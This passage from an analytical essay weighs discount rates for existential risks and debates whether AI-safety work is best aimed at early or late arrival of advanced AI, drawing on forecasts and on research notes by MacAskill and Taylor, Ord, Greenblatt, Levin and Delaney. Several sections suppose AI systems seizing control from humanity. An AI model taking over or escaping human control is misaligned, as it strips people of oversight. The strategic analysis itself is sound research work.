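| UK social insurance, proposed | The same, for protection against disasters | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | 2.0 |
| US lower rate, 2003 version | Money, including lives priced in money | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0.35 |
| US higher rate, 2003 version | The same | 7% | 7% | 7% | 0.01 |

The standard British rates and both American rates put A first, while the British health rate and the proposed rate for social insurance put B first. Extinction is mainly a loss of lives, so the health rate is a better guide than the standard one. But even the health rate is too high for this purpose, because 1% of its 1.5% is an allowance for catastrophes and other risks. Freeman and Groom point out that this 1% mixes existential risk, the risk that an individual dies and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unknown proportions.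 The unconditional probabilities of A and B already allow for existential risk, and obsolescence affects what the work achieves. Removing the whole 1% leaves a pure time preference of 0.5%, at which B is about three times as important as A.

A money rate can also be applied to lives without distorting the ranking, provided that the price of a life rises over time. Freeman and Groom want to replace the separate health rate with this approach. They suggest that the value of health might rise by about 2% a year as people get richer, which would make no material difference to the results under the February rules. With their proposed standard rate, B is 0.52 times as important as A if the price of a life never changes, twice as important if it rises by 1.5% a year, and 3.1 times as important if it rises by 2%. Someone who applies a 3% rate to threats a century apart therefore needs to say how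 the price of a life changes over that century.

Health economists disagree about whether the same discount rate suits both money and health. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion from November 2026, Hayden Holmes says that people can't save health as they can money. They might accept slightly worse health now to be healthier when they are old. This is a reason not to infer a discount rate for health from people's choices about money, but it concerns choices within one person's life and doesn't tell us how to compare generations.

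Britain's HM Treasury has limited these calculations to 125 years since 2018, which also favours near threats. A catastrophe in year 10 then counts as the loss of 115 years of human life, and one in year 100 as the loss of only 25. Even without discounting, the limit would make B just 1.09 times as important as A and exclude a catastrophe in year 130. Freeman and Groom recommend that officials assess effects beyond 125 years directly, without a standard discount rate, because small errors in the rate compound into very large ones over such periods.

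### Existential threats against present needs

Discounting also weakens the case for working on existential risk at all, as the first table in this section shows. When ρ goes from zero to 1%, B's advantage over A falls from a factor of five to a factor of two. But the expected loss from A falls from 100 years of human life to 0.9, and the loss from B falls from 500 years to 1.8. Both threats become more than a hundred times less important relative to helping people now.

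With a discount rate ρ of 1% and no hazard, the whole future is worth only about 100 present years, however long humanity would have lasted. If two threats are thirty years apart, the same rate reduces the importance of the later one relative to the earlier one by only about a quarter. The discount rate may therefore affect whether a foundation works on existential risk far more than it affects which risk the foundation chooses.

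Ord's *Robust Longterm Comparisons* gives an extreme example from the same formula. At a discount rate of 1% a year, damage that begins in 500 years and continues for a billion years is less bad than one year of the same damage today. By the formula, it is equivalent to about eight months of that damage today.

Mosquito nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100, give a more practical comparison. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the number of future lives, 10¹⁴, AI safety work saved 100 lives per $100. At a ρ of 1%, those lives count as about ten billion, and the figure drops to 0.01. Including the eight billion people alive now raises it to about 0.018, still below the nets. The pandemic spending goes from nearly as effective as the nets to thousands of times less effective.

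Existential risk still matters to someone who discounts. At a ρ of 1%, work that removed a tenth of the risk from B would be worth about two months of life for everyone on Earth. Whether to pay for it would depend on its cost, as with any other public project.

### When faster science might end civilisation

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether we should want science to go faster if it will also help people build deadly viruses. The answer depends on how much we value the future. He compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause would delay the new dangers, but later people would be slightly poorer and die slightly younger.

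Clancy introduces the calculation with a parent who cares equally about a child and a grandchild. The child will be born just as engineered viruses become a serious danger. An extra year of science brings that danger forward by a year, which gives both descendants an extra chance *d* of losing their lives (the grandchild would never be born if the child died). The benefits arrive later, so only the grandchild receives them. Clancy estimates that higher income would add 0.125% to the value of the grandchild's life and better health another 0.26%, or about 0.39% in total. The parent should therefore want the extra year of science if 2*d* is less than 0.39%, so if *d* is below about 0.2%.

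If the parent also cares about a great-grandchild, who benefits too, the limit rises to 0.26%, and with one more generation it rises to 0.29%. So when the danger is an ordinary disaster, caring more about the future strengthens the case for faster science, because the benefits last longer than the extra year of danger.

To estimate *d*, Clancy uses a tournament in which 170 people debated and forecast existential risks. About half were experts in the relevant subjects, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting near-term events. He calculates that their forecasts imply an extra yearly death rate of 0.002% to 0.04%. The whole range is well below the limit, which favours faster science as long as civilisation survives.

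Including the end of civilisation can reverse this conclusion. In one version of Clancy's model, using the experts' forecasts, faster science is not worth the risk if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With no hazard, the future is worth exactly 100 years at a ρ of 1%. It is worth 200 years at 0.5%, which favours slower science, and 50 years at 2%, which favours faster science. This comparison is rough because changing ρ would also change the value of the benefits, which Clancy's 100-year limit treats as fixed.

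The choice of forecasters matters just as much. By Clancy's estimate, the experts put the yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters did. If nothing else in the calculation changed, using the superforecasters' figure would raise the limit from 100 years to about 14,000. The future is worth that much only if ρ and λ total less than about 0.007% a year. So even someone with no pure time preference would want faster science if the hazard rate were Ng's 0.01%. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, though he found the experts' concern serious enough to devote most of his report to it. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, so neither group gives us a firm estimate.

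Clancy discounts future welfare because he assumes that each year brings some chance of a change so large that past trends stop being a useful guide, such as a nuclear war or explosive growth caused by AI. His reason is not that later people matter less. If pausing science would not affect what happens after such a change, the comparison can leave out those later years. Mintz-Woo discounts for irrelevant events on the same grounds. The method fails if science itself changes the chance of extinction, so Clancy models that possibility separately.

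### Comparisons that no discount rate can change

In some comparisons between extinction and other long-term effects, ρ cancels out. Ord noticed this in *The AI Dilemma*, an earlier paper by Charles Jones on how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the economic benefits of advanced AI. In Jones's main model, people either develop the technology now or never. If it doesn't kill them, it permanently raises everyone's quality of life.

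Let *V* be the value of the whole future without the technology, after whatever discounting we choose. If the technology multiplies the quality of life by *k* in every year, the future becomes worth *kV*. If humanity has a probability *s* of surviving the technology's development, the gamble is worth *skV*. People should take it if *skV* is greater than *V*, which means *s* must be greater than 1/*k*. They should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to make life twice as good, and up to a 90% chance to make it ten times as good.

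The discount rate affects only *V*, which appears on both sides, so it shrinks the benefit and the danger in the same proportion. Ord shows that this holds far beyond Jones's model. The population can grow or shrink, the discount rate can change from year to year, and later risks of extinction can follow any pattern. The answer also stays the same if we care about people's average welfare in each period instead of the total. The gamble can change the immediate risk of extinction, but it must leave the population, the discount rates and the later risks unchanged, and must multiply the quality of life by the same factor at every date.

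Accepting a 90% risk of extinction for a chance at lives ten times as good sounds absurd, partly because people easily confuse a life that good with an income ten times as high. On the scale Clancy uses, a year of healthy life at today's average income is worth 2 units, and welfare rises with the logarithm of income. Income would have to rise more than sevenfold to double the value of a year, and about 66-million-fold to make it ten times as valuable, so economic growth alone could hardly justify such a gamble.

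If the technology also made humanity safer afterwards, ρ would matter again. Suppose it lowered the later hazard rate from 0.1% to 0.01% a year. With no pure time preference, the future would be worth ten times as much as before, but with a ρ of 1%, it would be worth only 9% more. A person who doesn't discount would accept a much larger immediate risk to gain that safety than a person who discounts at 1%.

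The comparisons that Ord describes also exclude threats at different dates. Threat A would take away everything after year 10, and B only what comes after year 100. With a hazard rate of 0.01%, the ninety years in between contain less than 1% of the value of everything after year 10 if ρ is zero, but about 60% if ρ is 1%. If both threats were due in the same year, they would take away the same future, and B would be five times as important as A at every discount rate.

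The rate also matters if people can make a technology safer by waiting. Ord notes that the people most worried about AI generally want to develop it more slowly and carefully, rather than give it up forever. Suppose that a technology would double the quality of life, that launching it now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that a delay would cut the risk to 5%. If there are no other dangers, it is worth waiting up to about 2 years if ρ is 5%, 12 years if it is 1% and 118 years if it is 0.1%. If ρ is zero, there is no limit to how long it is worth waiting.

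## Whether work aimed at an early arrival date does more: the dispute over AI

Discounting has little effect on how people should prepare for advanced AI, because most of the dates under discussion are too close together. At a ρ of 1%, a catastrophe in 2045 counts only about 16% less than the same catastrophe in 2027. Leverage, or how much a piece of work would achieve if AI arrived on a given date, matters more. The debate about leverage is most detailed for AI, because nobody knows when it will arrive and different kinds of work suit different dates.

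Current forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because people are forecasting different things. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean a system an AI company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AI with all human cognitive abilities within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

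Ord's median of 2038 is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. A panel convened by the Forecasting Research Institute is at the slow end, with a median of 2050. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), the panel was forecasting AI that beats experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

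Ord and the panel gave their dates in the spring of 2026. In August, Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, reported that its forecasts had hardly changed. In November, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI development at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical speed, mostly because of AI itself, though it said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland then moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. A forecast that moved this far in three months, mainly because of one report about one company, could easily move again.

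### Whether success is worth more on some dates

People who favour preparing for early AI usually argue that they can reduce the danger more if it comes soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, adds that the value of reducing the danger depends on how good the future would then be. They compare three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without human help:

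- **2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably builds it. Capabilities then rise abruptly, governments have done little to prepare, and the people working on safety have more money than they can usefully spend in time.
- **2035.** Governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI at the present level or better. The United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it.
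- **2045.** The two countries are about equally likely to lead. Capabilities probably rise more slowly after automation, and safety researchers have had twenty more years to work out what to do.

Their calculation separates two kinds of work. One lowers the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. The other improves the future that follows if people avoid a takeover, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. If *s* is the chance of avoiding a takeover and *V* is the value of the future in that case, then

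value of work against takeover = (increase in *s*) × *V*

value of work on the future = *s* × (increase in *V*)

*V* runs from 0, the value of a future under AI takeover, to 1, the best future humanity could achieve. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated *V* for each date by guessing four probabilities and multiplying them. They guessed each probability on the assumption that there had been no takeover and that none of the problems in the rows above it had occurred.

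| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controlling nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure to reflect well or to reconcile different values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
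| Product (*V*) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

On these figures, the future is worth roughly 30% to 50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and 62% to 75% more than if it arrives in 2045. MacAskill and Taylor give 55% to 90% for the comparison with 2045, partly because they print the product of Taylor's four factors for that year as 0.14, when it is 0.16.

Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the third and fourth rows. The first two rows alone would give an advantage of only 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers in the later rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure of his in the fourth. They add that on another day they could easily have concluded that the future would be most valuable with early AI. The estimate of 30% to 50% is therefore weak evidence that 2035 is better. Even if it is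 right, it is a small correction compared with the tenfold increase in work that a late problem would receive in Cotton-Barratt's model.

The low values of *V* may matter more than the differences between dates. If humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding a takeover, then on MacAskill's figures, raising *V* by one percentage point would be worth 13 to 21 times as much as lowering the chance of takeover by one point. The two changes may not be equally easy to make, but someone who shares his pessimism about the values of powerful people has a strong reason to work on the future after takeover, and that work suits later dates better.

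### Different dates for researchers and funders

MacAskill and Taylor recommend different dates for different people. Researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably aim at the early scenario, because they can lower the risk of takeover by more than the 30% to 50% needed to make up for the less valuable future. Few people have enough experience to be useful within a year or two, so their time is scarce if AI comes early.

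Funders, by contrast, need time, because money can't produce experienced researchers in a few months and a new organisation can't spend tens of millions well right away. If AI comes around 2035, they can build up projects gradually. A slower rise in capabilities might also give them time to pay for safety research by AI systems that people still control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders who want to prevent an AI takeover to plan for a date closer to 2035.

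They tentatively recommend that work on the future after takeover has been avoided focus on arrival dates more than ten years away. They think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives late, because researchers will know more, more people will be working on the danger and capabilities will probably rise more slowly. But present systems learn from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to teach them human values, and a later kind of AI might lack that advantage. They are unsure whether people could improve *V* more in 2045 than in 2027, since people would understand more by then but would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI.

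A later date also gives the effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the money and staff for this work, more time to grow. MacAskill and Taylor think it could keep growing by 10% to 25% a year. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the EA Forum copy of their note, bases that range on estimates for 2015 to 2021. Eight years at those rates would multiply the movement's resources by two to six. But if everyone else's work on the problem grew as fast, each dollar would achieve correspondingly less. Given the diminishing returns in Cotton-Barratt's model, a donor who invests for a later date gains leverage only if the money grows faster than the total work on the problem.

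### Ord's case for slow projects

Ord argues that everyone should consider a wide range of dates plausible, because informed people continue to disagree. His own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In March 2026 even Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI early, had an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. His forecast implied a 28% chance of AI better than top human experts during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, and 37% later. Planning only for the next term, because it was the most likely single term, would have ignored almost two thirds of the probability.

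A government has to hedge against early arrival while the date is still unknown. A wide range of possible dates doesn't justify planning for whichever one it likes. Ord compares a government that does this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The government also can't wait for certainty, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events are under way.

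Ord thinks that people already working on AI risk may neglect the later arrival dates in the range. He considers several kinds of project undervalued, including founding a research field or organisation, building a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, completing a doctorate, training students, and rising through a large organisation. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord reckons this has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations.

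A book takes about five years to have an effect, counting from the first plan until enough people have read it. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. If the book is worthless in that case and keeps its full value otherwise, it loses a fifth of its expected value. To match a project that takes effect immediately, it therefore needs to be only 1.25 times as good. He concedes that work on AI safety is also more neglected now than it will be later, which sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI's possible arrival.

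How much to deduct depends heavily on the forecast. If there were an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before the book had any effect and make it useless, the book would lose half its expected value. It would otherwise have to be twice as good as the immediate project to be worth as much. Many books and doctorates would not be, though a successful new research field might.

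### How much rests on threefold leverage

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees with much of what Ord says about uncertainty, but thinks most people should still concentrate on early AI. If AI arrives early, he expects fewer people to be working on the problem, and he thinks they can target their work better because less will have changed by then. He also expects early AI to be more dangerous, which he thinks makes most kinds of work more effective, and he finds that people reason better about concrete, near problems. Before METR's November report, he put the chance of full automation of AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

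In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Levin turns Greenblatt's view into a calculation. Levin objects to treating AI's arrival as a deadline, since some of the most important decisions may come after it. Greenblatt accordingly places 15% of what he calls decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Levin multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage, which is 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036, and one third after that. Rescaled to total 100%, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

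Levin took the multipliers from the median answers to a 2024 internal survey at CG, which asked a slightly different question. He calls this crude and says the numbers are quite possibly "totally wrong". The table shows the results of applying other multipliers to the same shares of decision importance.

| Leverage before 2029, in 2029–2036 and afterwards | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
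|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Milder: 2, 1, ½ | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| Levin's: 3, 1, ⅓ | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Favouring late work: ½, 1, 2 | 6% | 19% | 15% | 60% |

With equal leverage, the period before 2029 is the least important of the four and the period after 2036 the most important. Levin's multipliers make early work nine times as effective as late work, which reverses this order. The last row could suit someone who works on the future after takeover and expects to achieve more if AI arrives late. Every row uses the same dates from Greenblatt, so people who agree on when the important decisions will come can still disagree about what to prepare for.

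Levin applies the calculation to someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy or go straight into a policy job. The degree would make this person 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. The student gives up the work before 2029, worth 15 points at equal leverage, and gains 18 points, which is 40% of the 45 points between 2029 and 2036, so the degree is slightly better. If leverage before 2029 is three times as high, the loss rises to 45 points while the gain stays at 18, and the job is much better.

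The job wins if early leverage exceeds 1.2, so in this example Levin could have overestimated that leverage by more than a factor of two without changing the result. But the example was nearly a tie even with equal leverage, since the job would then win if the share of decision importance before 2029 rose from 15% to about 18%.

A project with large enough benefits can still be worthwhile under Levin's multipliers. Suppose somebody gives up all useful work until 2029 to found an organisation that will make them more effective in every later period. To be worth it, the organisation has to make them at least 18% more effective with equal leverage, or 77% with Levin's multipliers. Most degrees wouldn't meet the higher threshold, but a project that multiplies its founder's effect several times over would. Levin doesn't reject such projects, and isn't sure that the field as a whole needs to shift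 much further towards work aimed at early AI.

### Where the two sides disagree

Delaney lists the considerations on each side in *What timelines to act on*. Hardly anyone denies that early AI is more neglected, but people disagree about how much this matters. The answer also changes as people respond to it. If hundreds of people move to work on early AI because it is neglected, it becomes less neglected.

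They also mostly agree that the near future is easier to predict. Someone preparing for 2028 knows which companies, methods and politicians are likely to matter, while someone preparing for 2035 doesn't. Ord notes that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. But this uncertainty hinders only work that depends on such details. A lawyer drafting rules for today's leading companies needs to know who they are, while a teacher training students in AI governance can let them adapt later. Ord concludes that people preparing for late AI should rely less on the details of today's world and be open to policies that would fail in it.

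People disagree about how great the danger is. Delaney describes an argument for focusing on early AI, which he calls firefighting. If AI will probably go well, most of the remaining danger may lie in unusually early arrivals. He contrasts this with "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games. If AI will probably go badly, humanity's best hope may be a late arrival, so people should work to make the most of that.

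Both arguments can follow from the same S-shaped curve, on which extra effort helps most when the chance of success is near 50%. In the simplest version, the effect of a little more effort is proportional to the chance of success times the chance of failure. If the risk of catastrophe is 30% with early AI and 5% with late AI, effort has about four times as much effect in the early case. If the risks are 95% and 60%, it has about five times as much effect in the late case. Early AI is more dangerous in both examples, so Greenblatt's argument that danger increases leverage holds only when catastrophe isn't close to certain.

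Political conditions can favour work aimed at either an early or a late arrival. Delaney suggests that safety advocates may do better to plan for a later American government if the present one is unlikely to listen to them. Ord thinks that by 2035 unemployment caused by AI may have made much stricter regulation acceptable. He also fears that people who warn of AI risk may have lost credibility by then because the disaster they seemed to predict has not happened.

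Delaney finds the case for early dates a bit stronger overall and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. Ord's forecast gives a 20% chance by early 2031 and 50% by 2038, which would put that date around 2033. The 30th percentile is a compromise for a whole field, but Delaney thinks employees of AI companies and people in key government posts should concentrate on very early arrival, and high-school students on later dates, even if they all believe the same forecast.

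### Which work for late AI can wait

Delaney's remaining argument for work on early AI is option value. If people prepare for early AI and it doesn't come, they will still have time to prepare for late AI, but they get no second chance if they prepare for late AI and it comes early. This seems to imply that work on late AI should wait.

This argument is convincing for work that later people could do equally well. For example, a technical study of how to control the AI systems of 2045 can wait, because nobody knows how those systems will work and researchers in 2040 will have a much clearer idea. Detailed plans for regulating whichever company leads in 2045 can wait for the same reason. But in these cases option value largely overlaps with neglectedness, because the late problem will receive more work simply by having more years in which people can work on it. Anyone who has already allowed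 for that in estimating leverage shouldn't add a bonus for being able to wait.

The argument fails for work that compounds. Suppose a field grows by 20% a year. If its founders start five years later and it then grows at the same rate, it will be only 40% as large at every later date as it would have been. A late start might shrink the field less than this if public alarm about AI makes recruitment easier, and parts of the field are probably already growing faster for that reason. Even so, the founders can't recover the lost years just by working harder at the end.

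It also fails for work with serial depth, whose stages have to follow one another. Delaney cites some international agreements as an example. MacAskill and Taylor cite politicians who start in state or junior national offices and may reach influential positions ten or twenty years later. Someone who waits until 2040 to support them will be too late to help them reach those positions by 2045. An AI safety community in China would also take a long time to build, and it matters most if AI arrives late, when China is more likely to lead. MacAskill and Taylor themselves say that some work for late AI has to start now.

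Avoiding decisions that would be hard to reverse also can't wait. If safety advocates stake their reputation on a disaster by a certain year and the year passes without one, they can't recover that reputation by being more careful afterward. A foundation that puts all its money into today's leading AI companies may do well if AI comes early, but if it comes late, those companies may have lost their lead or their value, and the foundation may have little left to spend when the money would be most useful.

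Greenblatt replies that work that prepares for early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work that prepares for late AI is less useful if AI comes early. MacAskill and Taylor partly agree, because researchers who prepare for early AI also build a community that can turn to other problems later. Preparing for early AI can also do harm. One critic of Greenblatt's view objected that companies such as Anthropic use the possibility of early AI to justify pushing the technology forward, on the grounds that someone careful should be in front. This objection seems worth taking seriously, since the first efforts in AI safety, which included the founding of OpenAI, have a mixed record.

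### After the November forecasts

The forecasts of November 2026 have changed what each side has to show. In Levin's calculation, the case for early work rested on the multiplier of 3, because only 15% of decision importance came before 2029. If the true share is 50%, then even with equal leverage, a project that keeps a person from doing any useful work until 2029 has to double their later effect to be worth it. With threefold leverage before 2029 and no penalty for later years, the project has to quadruple that effect.

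Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, gives a median estimate of perhaps early 2028 for the arrival of superintelligence if nobody slows development. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work that is unlikely to pay off in the next six to twelve months. He argues that they should switch to persuading AI companies or the government of California to slow or pause development, or to lobbying the federal government if a serious incident makes it receptive. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, makes a similar appeal to people who have spent years building skills and contacts for later use. She used to hedge when such people asked her whether to move into AI safety, but she no longer does.

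Their advice is strongest for someone who can contribute immediately. A student with no relevant experience who gives up a degree may gain very little before 2028 and lose a lot if AI arrives in 2035. Zvi is more cautious than either of them. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

The forecasts with the earliest dates also assume that nobody slows AI down. The AI Futures Project explained in August that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically possible, and Lifland and colleagues made a similar assumption in November while calling for a pause. If campaigners won a pause, AI would arrive later than forecast, leaving more time to train people, build institutions and negotiate treaties. A long pause would probably depend on such treaties, so some of this slow work would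 have to start before anyone knew whether the campaign would succeed.
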